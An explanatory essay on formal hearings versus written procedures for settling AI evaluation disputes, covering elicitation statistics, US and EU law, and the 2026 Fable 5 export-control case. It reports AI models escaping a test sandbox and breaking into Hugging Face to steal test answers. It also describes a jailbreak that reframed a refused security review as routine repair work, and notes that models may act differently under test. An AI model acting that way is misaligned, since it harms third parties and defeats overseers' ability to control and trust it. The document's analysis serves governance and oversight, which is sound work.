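# How Regulators Can Settle Disputes over AI Evaluations: Formal Hearings and Written Procedures

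## AI evaluations, regulators and the two kinds of procedure

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how well its safeguards hold. Developers run evaluations before they release a model, specialist outside organisations run others, and governments have started to act on the results. If a test suggests that a model could help someone attack a power grid, a regulator may want to restrict the model, fine its developer or refuse to license it. The developer may argue that the test is wrong, and so may an outside group that thinks the regulator has been too lenient. Legal systems have two broad ways of settling such disputes. In a formal hearing, which resembles a trial, witnesses testify under oath and the other side questions them. In a written procedure, the parties exchange documents and an official decides the case from them.

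### What an evaluation measures

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can perform a given task, often a dangerous one. A common kind in cybersecurity is modeled on a game called capture the flag. The testers set up a computer system with a deliberate flaw and hide a short string of text, the flag, where only an intruder who exploits the flaw could read it. They give the model a command line and a goal, and the model solves the task if it returns the flag. The score is the share of tasks solved, so a model that finds 12 flags out of 40 scores 30%.

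In a safeguard evaluation, testers try to bypass a model's protections against misuse. They start with requests the model should refuse, such as one to break into someone else's server, then reword them, wrap them in a story or split them into harmless-looking pieces. A method that works is called a jailbreak. Scoring takes more judgment than in capture-the-flag tests, because someone has to decide whether a partial or slightly wrong answer would have helped an attacker.

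Both kinds of score depend on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and effort that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. Suppose that a model solves a certain task one time in ten. A tester who allows a single attempt will probably record a failure. A tester who allows ten attempts, and counts the task as solved if any of them works, will record a success about 65% of the time. (If a model succeeds with probability $p$ on each of $k$ independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$.) Neither tester has made a mistake, and which score matters depends on the threat. The ten-attempt score better reflects the danger from an attacker who can tell when a break-in has worked and will keep trying until it does. The single-attempt score is more relevant when a failed attempt would give the attacker away.

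The same arithmetic applies to safeguards. If a filter stops 999 attempts in 1,000, an attacker who makes 1,000 tries will still get at least one through about 63% of the time. Tools matter too, since a model with a debugger and several hours may solve problems it fails to solve in a plain chat window. A low capability score could therefore mean either that the model cannot do the task or that the testers did not try hard enough. A high score is harder to dispute, though a developer can still object that the testers gave hints no real attacker would have.

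Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observed in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely reveals the precise conditions of an evaluation, or whether someone softened or withheld a bad result. They want independent auditors to have secure access to non-public material, and the audited company to have structured opportunities to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. This correction step is a small dispute procedure, and it would resolve many plain mistakes before a regulator saw the report. It would help less with disagreements about what a result means, because there the company wants to change the conclusions, which the auditors are supposed to protect from its influence.

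### Rules for everyone and decisions about one party

Regulators set general standards for a whole class of companies through rulemaking, and make decisions about a particular party's licence, fine or model through adjudication. US federal agencies do both under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), the general statute on how agencies make decisions.

The U.S. House of Representatives' pending *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains an example of each kind of procedure. Section 3 would have a Commerce Department official write minimum requirements for large AI developers' safety frameworks by publishing a proposal, taking public comments, and then issuing a final rule. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce order one company to suspend one model. The rule would affect competing developers, who could all comment and lobby. The traditional reason for giving a company that receives an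 order a fuller chance to answer is that it bears the loss alone and the disputed facts concern its own product.

Disputes over a test can be hard to assign to one kind of procedure. A developer that objects to a test giving its model ten attempts per task is objecting to a method that the regulator will presumably use on every developer. If the regulator has already set the method by rule, a later hearing only has to cover whether the testers followed it and what they found. Otherwise, every hearing may also have to consider how AI should be tested.

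### Formal adjudication and written procedure

Formal adjudication is a trial-like proceeding with a neutral presiding officer, sworn evidence, cross-examination where needed, and a decision that rests only on the record. The presiding officer is the person or panel that runs the hearing and makes the first decision. In cross-examination, the opposing party questions a witness and can ask follow-up questions. The record is the closed body of evidence that a court also uses to review the decision. Because the record is closed, the presiding officer may not, for example, rely on a phone call from an intelligence agency that the developer never heard about.

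In a written procedure, the regulator decides based on documents, and the parties answer its findings in writing. The table shows the typical form of formal hearings and written procedures.

| | Formal adjudication | Written procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A presiding officer who took no part in the investigation, often with an appeal to the head of the agency | The regulator, often the same body that investigated |
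| What counts as evidence | Sworn testimony and the exhibits that the presiding officer admits | Test reports, data, expert statements and the party's written answers, usually without an oath |
| Who may question whom | Each side may cross-examine the other side's witnesses where the issue calls for it | The regulator may question the party; the party normally cannot question the regulator's testers |
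| What a court later sees | A transcript, the exhibits and findings that rest on them alone | The regulator's file and its written reasons |

In a formal adjudication over the ten-attempt test, the developer's lawyer could ask the tester under oath why she chose ten attempts, whether she had tried five, and what the score was with five. In a written procedure, the developer would submit a critique, perhaps with its own test results, and the regulator would respond in the decision. The tester might never have to explain herself to the developer, but she could take a week to check her logs before replying, which she could not do on a witness stand.

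Few real procedures match either column exactly. For example, a regulator can hold a hearing but limit it to contentions, which are specific, supported objections that a party asks the hearing to decide. "The test is unreliable" would not qualify, but "In 4 of the 12 successes the flag was visible in a log file" might. The regulator can also put a technical judge, chosen for scientific or engineering training, on the panel. Or it can take joint (or concurrent) expert evidence, in which opposing experts testify together and question each other.

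All of these take time, and a regulator that fears serious harm will not want to leave a model in use during the dispute. It may impose an interim measure, a restriction that takes effect before the dispute is decided. For a developer whose model will be obsolete within a year, the interim measure can matter more than the final decision.

### Who can act on an evaluation today

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main AI testing body, evaluates models but has no regulatory power of its own. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It also lacks formal authorisation from Congress, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The draft bill, which two House members released in June 2026, would have written the center into law with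 $100 million a year for three years.

The executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), did not give CAISI new powers either. It put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency in charge of a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The NSA director determines which models count as "covered frontier models". Commerce has only a consulting role, through NIST. The order does not mention CAISI, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) pointed out that the assessments may build on evaluations CAISI has already done. Developers may volunteer access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

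Section 3(c) states that the order does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. The order nonetheless offers little help to a developer that disagrees with the NSA director. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", and under section 5(c), a standard clause in executive orders, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

It is hard to know how this works in practice. Officials finished the voluntary testing framework by the beginning of August, but it was still confidential in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or disclose who took part. In October, Conner (2026) described the arrangement in *The Many Open Questions* as a de facto licensing system. If that is right, developers face something like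 a licence without the usual procedures.

Commerce does have power through export controls, and it has used them over a safeguard test. In June 2026 it suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) relays Anthropic's account that the concern was a possible jailbreak and that the company received no detailed written support for it.

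The European Commission has enforced the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. It can evaluate models and impose interim measures and fines. The Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) gives providers at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings in writing.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and which takes effect in January 2027, is similar, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Neither law lets an official halt a model because of a test score. A test would instead serve as evidence that a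 company broke the law, for instance by skipping an evaluation it had promised or misreporting the result. Because the attorney general has to go to court, the developer would get sworn witnesses and cross-examination under ordinary court procedure.

### Whether federal law offers a hearing

Congress has not created a hearing for developers that contest an AI evaluation, and older statutes help only in limited cases. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Commerce must offer a formal hearing before it imposes a civil penalty, but the Act exempts most other export-control decisions from the APA's procedures. A company can therefore demand a formal hearing when Commerce fines it for breaking an export order, but not when it receives the order.

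Proposals to license AI go back several years. In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, that would have created a federal agency to issue permits for the most advanced systems. Refusing a permit is clearly an adjudication, so any scheme of this kind must settle who hears the applicant's objections.

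The newest bill in this line is the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, it would require NSA review before a model is released. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deploying the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. This protects developers from slow reviews, but MeriTalk reported no hearing or appeal through which they could challenge a mistaken one.

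Under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The term broadly means a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A test might well trigger this power, because the largest developers would have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation. If that organisation concluded that a model posed such a risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

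The Secretary could then issue a provisional order, which is effectively an interim measure. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard first, unless the Secretary determined in writing that there was no time. After receiving the order, the developer would have 10 days to apply for an expedited hearing, and the Secretary would have to hold it and decide within 30 days of the application. The order would lapse no later than 45 days after service, so the Secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings before then to keep the restriction in place. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on new findings.

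This hearing is a rather limited hybrid of the two procedures in the table above. The House bill would require the Secretary to disclose all the information behind the order, including any technical assessment, and to bear the burden of proof. Those are substantial protections for a developer that wants to know how the testers got their result. But the Secretary who issued the order would also make the decision, perhaps through a hearing officer the Secretary chooses, who would not need to be independent or technically trained. The bill cites the APA's rulemaking section for its rules but none of the APA's formal-hearing sections for this hearing, and it has no provision on oaths or cross-examination.

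The burden of proof is also lighter than it first appears. The Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but the bill doesn't define the phrase. Federal procurement rules use the same standard for suspending a contractor and define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief. That is a much lower standard than showing that something is more likely than not.

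Except on constitutional claims, courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, or at all if the provisional order lapsed after 45 days. Challenges to a final order would go to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which could set the order aside only if it was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", or otherwise unlawful. In return, developers would gain some certainty, because section 8 would be the only way any federal official, including the President, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

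The bill's prospects are unclear. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in July with the backing of Representative Lori Trahan, and *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that by 1 December Trahan was reworking the text and might go ahead without him. Her party takes control of both chambers in January. The reported changes concern state laws, incident reports and audits of AI systems that help to build their successors, not the hearing in section 8.

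## What people disagree about when they dispute an AI evaluation

A developer that disputes a test result may be accusing the testers of dishonesty, questioning their method, claiming that a rival's model can do the same thing, or arguing that the risk is worth taking. A regulator needs different evidence to answer each objection, and evidence alone cannot settle whether the risk is worth taking. Most disputes involve several of these objections.

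### Four kinds of disagreement

Disputes about conduct concern what someone did or knew. A regulator may suspect that a developer withheld a bad result, or a developer may suspect that a tester rigged the task. The evidence consists of logs, emails and the accounts of people who may have a reason to lie.

Some disputes are about what a test measured. The developer may object to how the testers elicited the model's capabilities, or argue that they ran too few trials for the score to be reliable. Contamination is another common complaint. If the developer trained the model on text that included the test's tasks and solutions, a high score may only show that the model memorised them. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently from how it would in use, which can make the score too high or too low.

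In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI had switched off the models' safety filters to measure how well they could hack, and they broke into Hugging Face because they reasoned that it might store the test's answers. A score obtained with stolen answers would be a poor measure of how well the models can do the test's tasks, although the theft itself is good evidence of hacking ability.

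Some disputes are about what a model adds to the tools people already have. If a free program finds the same security flaws as the model, restricting the model may protect nobody.

People can agree on all the facts and still disagree about how much risk is acceptable. For example, two officials may both believe that a model would help defenders a great deal and a few criminals a little, yet disagree about whether to allow it. Further tests cannot settle this disagreement because it is about values.

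### Adjudicative and legislative facts

American administrative law sorts factual disputes using a distinction that the law professor Kenneth Culp Davis proposed in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1942. Adjudicative facts concern the parties to a dispute, such as what they did and why. Legislative facts are the general facts that officials rely on when they make law or policy, such as how often attackers get more than one try. Davis thought a party should be able to contest adjudicative facts in a trial-like hearing, because it usually knows the most about its own affairs. For legislative facts, written argument is generally enough.

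Disputes about conduct fit this scheme well because they involve adjudicative facts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly reserves trial-type procedures for questions such as a witness's credibility or a party's motive.

Disputes over measurement can involve adjudicative or legislative facts. How many attempts the testers allowed is an adjudicative fact, but whether ten attempts fairly represent a real attacker is a legislative one. Contamination is adjudicative, and the developer holds the training data that would prove it. Whether a particular model behaves differently under test is also a fact about one party's product, but Davis's reason for a hearing is weaker here because the developer may not know the answer either. The developer's lawyers can question the people who ran the test, but the answer probably has to come from more experiments.

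The scheme helps least with disputes about how a model compares with others. What other companies' models can do is a general fact about the world, so Davis would presumably have called it legislative. But it can decide one company's case, and it is specific enough to check in a laboratory within days.

Whether a risk is acceptable is a judgement informed by legislative facts, not a fact of either type. If a statute sets a numerical threshold, the legislature has already made much of that judgement, and the parties can argue about whether a model exceeds the threshold.

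### A worked example

Suppose a law requires a licence for any model that succeeds at a certain kind of cyberattack more than 20% of the time. The developer runs 60 trials and records 6 successes (10%). The regulator runs 60 trials of the same tasks with better tools and a longer time limit, and records 18 successes (30%).

Neither figure is exact, because 60 trials are only a sample. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the range of true success rates that fit the data. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ trials it is

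$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z \approx 1.96$ for 95% confidence. The table gives the results, along with what would happen if both sides ran ten times as many trials and saw the same rates.

| Test | Successes | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, 60 trials | 6 | 10% | 5–20% |
| Regulator, 60 trials | 18 | 30% | 20–43% |
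| Developer, 600 trials | 60 | 10% | 8–13% |
| Regulator, 600 trials | 180 | 30% | 26–34% |

With 60 trials, both intervals just contain the 20% threshold, since the developer's ends at 20.1% and the regulator's starts at 19.9%. The burden of proof could decide the case, because a regulator that must show the rate is above 20% narrowly fails on its own data, and so does a developer that must show it is below 20%.

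The choice of statistical test also matters. A one-sided test, which only checks whether the rate is on a particular side of the line, would let each party prove its case from its own trials. At 95% confidence, the developer could say the rate is at most about 18%, and the regulator could say it is at least about 21%. These calculations also assume the trials are independent. If the 60 trials were six attempts at each of ten tasks, the uncertainty would probably be larger.

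With 600 trials, the sampling problem largely goes away, but the parties still disagree. The developer now has solid evidence that the rate is below 20% with its tools, and the regulator has equally solid evidence that the rate is above 20% with different tools. Even the gap in the original results is not easily explained by luck, since a gap that large would turn up only about once in a hundred comparisons if both setups were equally effective. Both parties have measured correctly, and more trials cannot show whose tools the law should count.

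The right test conditions depend on which attackers the threshold is meant to stop. Unless a rule has already fixed those conditions, the presiding officer has to make policy while deciding a case about one company.

### The Fable 5 dispute of June 2026

The dispute over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 involved all four kinds of disagreement. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model but have different protections. Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners for defensive security work, while Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would still reach only low-risk material. It calls this buffer a safety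 margin.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then tested the protections. Anthropic showed their report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had advised the government. She described it in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by Luta Security, the company she runs. The researchers gave Fable 5 code with known or planted flaws and asked for a security review, which the model refused. It complied when they presented the job as routine repair work, and they turned its output by hand into scripts that tested the repairs. Anthropic added that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

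Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) has a timeline of what followed. Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. On Friday, officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details beyond a "national security threat".

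At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Lutnick named a risk. Officials feared that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia could deploy the models, according to a Reuters story in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, as Bloomberg reported in News Times (2026). *Is Access to Fable an Export?* in the Harvard Law Review pointed out that he also did not say which military intelligence uses the models enabled.

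This left Anthropic with no test result to respond to. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that it had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. It had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. A developer cannot easily challenge a test's number of trials or the tools used in it if it has to guess which test it is disputing.

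### What the two sides disagreed about

Much of the public argument was about the two sides' conduct. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers and used to be the White House's AI czar, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said that a trusted partner found a way past the guardrails, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei declined. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to Anthropic denied this, saying the company never refused to fix anything and received no details in the first call. The two sides also disagreed about whether Amodei had been hard to reach.

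Accounts also conflicted over what the government knew before the release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had helped test Fable 5 and approved its deployment, which is hard to reconcile with their alarm three days later. Phone records and a few hours of sworn testimony would probably settle most of these questions. Instead, the public got anonymous briefings and an account from Sacks, who presented it as what he believed after talking with people inside and outside government.

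People also disagreed about the administration's motive for the export controls. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let it use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection between the blacklisting and the export controls. But the law professor Alan Rozenshtein noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had celebrated the controls as vindicating the Pentagon's decision. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that some AI export controls may be warranted, told CyberScoop that the administration's hostility to Anthropic raised serious questions about its reasons (*Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*).

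The measurement dispute was about what Amazon's researchers had shown. Fox Business reported that their workaround unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. In Anthropic's view, it exposed no capability unique to Mythos and reached only into the safety margin. Moussouris, who had read the report, sided with Anthropic. But a demonstration gives only a lower bound on what a bypass can do, so more persistent testers might have drawn out more.

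Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global (2026) reported that when members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. Anthropic reported that CAISI had tested both its old and its new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's testers thought better of the original safeguards than the order implied. But this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion, and safeguards that are extraordinarily strong by current standards can still be too weak for a particular model.

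Anthropic defended itself mainly by reporting that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. It did not give the number of attempts per model. About 100 security professionals made a similar argument in an open letter, as Kahn (2026) reported in *‘Fix this code’*. The letter is good evidence of what practitioners already do with other models, but weaker evidence about Amazon's findings, because Moussouris wrote that her fellow signatories had not yet read the report.

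An administration official told Axios that other models did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Both this and Anthropic's comparison can be true, because the official compared whole models, while Anthropic compared what researchers obtained through one bypass. The official's comparison is the relevant one if the bypass could unlock much more than the researchers obtained, so the parties were again disagreeing about measurement.

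It also matters which rival model a developer points to. Commerce could have restricted GPT-5.5 as well, so that model's abilities might equally be a reason for a second order. US export controls cannot reach the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which Anthropic also tested, so the comparison with Kimi is a better argument that the order achieved little. Four members of Congress, two from each party, raised these points in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations and red-team reports behind the order, and asked whether the department had held every model to the same standard.

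Even with those answers, the parties might have disagreed about how much risk was acceptable. Anthropic argued that perfect resistance to jailbreaks does not seem possible today, and that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Sacks replied that it is hard not to call a bypass serious when it lets someone operate a cyberweapon. Moussouris gave more weight to defenders, who need the same ability to find and fix flaws.

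The eventual fix involved the same trade-off. Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. A persistent user could still get past it, although Anthropic expects the information that gets through to be too limited to help an attacker. How much inconvenience to programmers this protection justifies is again a value judgement.

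Another issue was a question of law. A customer sued the government on 23 June, arguing among other things that using a model over the internet is not an export. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) thought the models' reported offensive capabilities gave the risk finding a factual basis in the public record, but that there was no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreign person on those grounds. Judges can decide a legal question like this on written briefs.

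### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

Anthropic concluded that the industry lacked an agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is, and it proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal resembles a system that security teams already use to rate software vulnerabilities. Four days earlier, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had published its own scale in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). The two scales overlap a good deal.

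| What the score depends on | Anthropic's criterion | CNAS's criterion |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous the unlocked material is, and whether people can already get it elsewhere | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many tasks or subjects the technique works for | Breadth of capability gain | Universality |
| Whether it works for one reply, a conversation or a long autonomous task | None | Depth |
| How much effort it takes to turn it into an attack | Ease of weaponization | None |
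| How easily other people can obtain it | Discoverability | Diffusion |

If Anthropic's account is correct, Amazon's technique would score low for capability gain and probably high for discoverability, since the press had described it within days. The government would presumably contest the capability score. A shared scale would narrow the dispute to that score, which testers could then try to reproduce.

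Using a scale to rate risk would not remove the value judgements. The Anthropic and CNAS scales both give a low rating to abilities that are already available, so a developer is responsible only for the danger its model adds. This is reasonable, but each new release raises the baseline for the next, so small increases could add up to a level of danger that nobody would have approved in one step. Someone also has to apply the scales. Anthropic would use its own to decide how quickly to respond to new jailbreaks. CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to run a standing process for reproducing each attack, testing it on other companies' models and rating the risk.

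### How the dispute ended

The order worked as an interim measure that never led to a decision on any of these questions. Anthropic's technical staff negotiated with officials almost daily while the models stayed offline. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. He wrote on X that the two sides had worked together to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). A licensing authority would use these words, although the president's executive order of 2 June had disclaimed mandatory licensing.

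*Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, examines Lutnick's letter. Anthropic had promised to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for model releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter has no criteria for reimposing them, and Anthropic would have no guaranteed notice, hearing or appeal.

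The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticized the process more harshly. It argued that nobody outside the negotiations knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what had made them safe again, and that the informality of the process made it "essentially undisputable". It considered this worse than formal licensing, which at least ties decisions to specific risks and gives companies a way to appeal. This is a notable concession, because Cato opposes drug-style approval for AI. However, it relied on Anthropic's account of how little evidence the government had supplied.

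The government could reply that negotiation was fast. It took 18 days, well under the 45 days a provisional order could last under the FRONTIER Act, and a fix was in place by the end. But a reasoned decision would have helped other developers, who still do not know whether a narrow bypass is enough to take a model off the market. In July, Kessler told them that his bureau had tools to limit models whose developers did not follow the executive order's voluntary process.

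### Disputes over a developer's own promises

In California, a dispute can be about a threshold that the developer set itself, because SB 53 holds large developers to their published safety frameworks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes both positions.

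OpenAI classed GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" risk in cybersecurity, the first model it had rated that way. The Midas Project read OpenAI's framework as requiring any such model to have safeguards against deception and sabotage by the AI itself, and it found no sign of them. OpenAI answered that the wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards were required only for models that could also work independently over long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do.

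The parties largely agreed on what OpenAI had done. They disagreed about the meaning of a document, which a judge could settle by reading it, and about measurement, which is harder to settle. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project countered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. If the proxies are doubtful, the outcome may depend on who has to prove what, as it did with 6 successes in 60 trials.

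The case also shows a risk in letting developers' own thresholds carry legal weight. OpenAI wrote in its report on the model that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold but was applying the classification anyway. That precaution exposed it to the accusation that it had not been cautious enough. A company worried about penalties might prefer to find that its model falls just short of the threshold.

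The Midas Project could not bring the case itself because only the state's attorney general can enforce SB 53, as the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) explained. The attorney general's office declined to confirm or deny that it was investigating.

In August OpenAI announced that another model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold in the company's framework, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. The company paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security. The next allegation was about conduct. In September the Midas Project said that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised for its Astra models, including one on loss of control, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. It is much easier to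 establish whether a company has published a document than whether a model is autonomous.

What a company knew is harder to establish. On 29 September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation that covered the Hugging Face break-in, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported his claim that OpenAI had knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, which made the attack "entirely foreseeable". He brought this claim under the state's law against unfair and fraudulent business practices. KQED found that SB 53 had not required OpenAI to report the break-in, because the law's reporting duty covers only incidents that kill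 or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes safety evaluations like those OpenAI was running.

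## Formal adjudication and when American law requires it

California has to prove its claims against OpenAI in court, but a federal agency that restricts a model by its own order would hold any hearing itself. The most formal kind of hearing follows sections 554, 556 and 557 of the Administrative Procedure Act. These sections apply only if another statute requires them, and judges have disagreed for decades about what statutory wording is enough to do so.

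### The steps of a formal adjudication

The licensing law from the worked example bars models that succeed at a certain cyberattack more than 20% of the time. Suppose the regulator's testers record 18 successes in 60 trials of a licensed developer's model, and the regulator wants to suspend the licence.

Formal adjudication begins with notice. Under section 554 of the *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives), the regulator must tell the developer the time and place of the hearing, the legal authority for it, and the matters of fact and law that the regulator asserts. When the Act was new, the Department of Justice (1947) advised agencies in a manual that a notice need not set out the evidence. The regulator would have to allege that the model exceeds 20%, but it could leave out the logs.

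The regulator must also give the developer a chance to settle if time and the public interest permit. Talks like those that ended the Fable 5 dispute are therefore a normal part of formal procedure. In a formal proceeding, however, the developer can insist on a hearing about whatever the talks leave unresolved.

An administrative law judge normally presides over a formal hearing. Agency heads may preside instead but rarely do, according to Jordan (2009), in *Chevron and Hearing Rights*. Administrative law judges work inside the agency, but another office sets their pay, and the agency cannot dismiss them without showing good cause to an independent board. The protection against dismissal is now weaker in practice, because the Justice Department announced in February 2025 that it considered the protection unconstitutional and would stop defending it.

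The Act also separates the staff who investigate and prosecute from those who decide. The regulator's testers could appear as witnesses, but they could not supervise the judge or advise her in private. She could not ask anyone about a disputed fact without telling both sides. The separation rule does not bind the head of the agency, who may approve an investigation and later decide the appeal. Section 557 bars interested outsiders from private contact with the decision-makers about the merits, and any such contact must go on the public record. The ban starts no later than the notice of hearing, so it would not have covered Amazon's calls to officials before the Fable 5 order, though it would have covered a similar call to the decision-maker a week later.

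The regulator has the burden of proof because it is proposing the order. The Supreme Court held in Steadman v. SEC (1981) that the proponent only has to show that its case is more likely true than not. That standard is much easier to meet than the 95% confidence statisticians usually ask for. If every true success rate was equally plausible beforehand, 18 successes in 60 trials make it about 97% likely that the rate is above 20%. But the developer's 6 successes in 60 make it about 97% likely that the rate is below 20% with the developer's tools, so the judge would still have to decide whose tools count.

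At a formal hearing, witnesses testify under oath, and the judge may also accept documents. Section 556 of the *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives) entitles a party to cross-examine only as far as "a full and true disclosure of the facts" requires, and the party must show why cross-examination is needed. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in Citizens Awareness Network v. United States (2004) that the Act gives parties no general right to demand each other's documents before the hearing. A developer that wants the test logs before then needs a statute or an agency rule that entitles it to them.

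The testimony, the exhibits and the papers the parties file make up the record, and the decision must rest on them alone. The one exception is that the agency may take "official notice" of a fact outside the record, but a party that objects in time must get a chance to show that the fact is wrong.

The judge then writes an initial decision. Section 557, in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, requires findings and reasons on every material issue, and a ruling on each finding that the parties propose. The initial decision becomes the agency's decision unless someone appeals, in which case the head of the agency can decide the whole case afresh. The official whose staff brought the case could therefore overturn an independent judge's ruling in a developer's favor.

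### Initial licences and decisions that rest on tests

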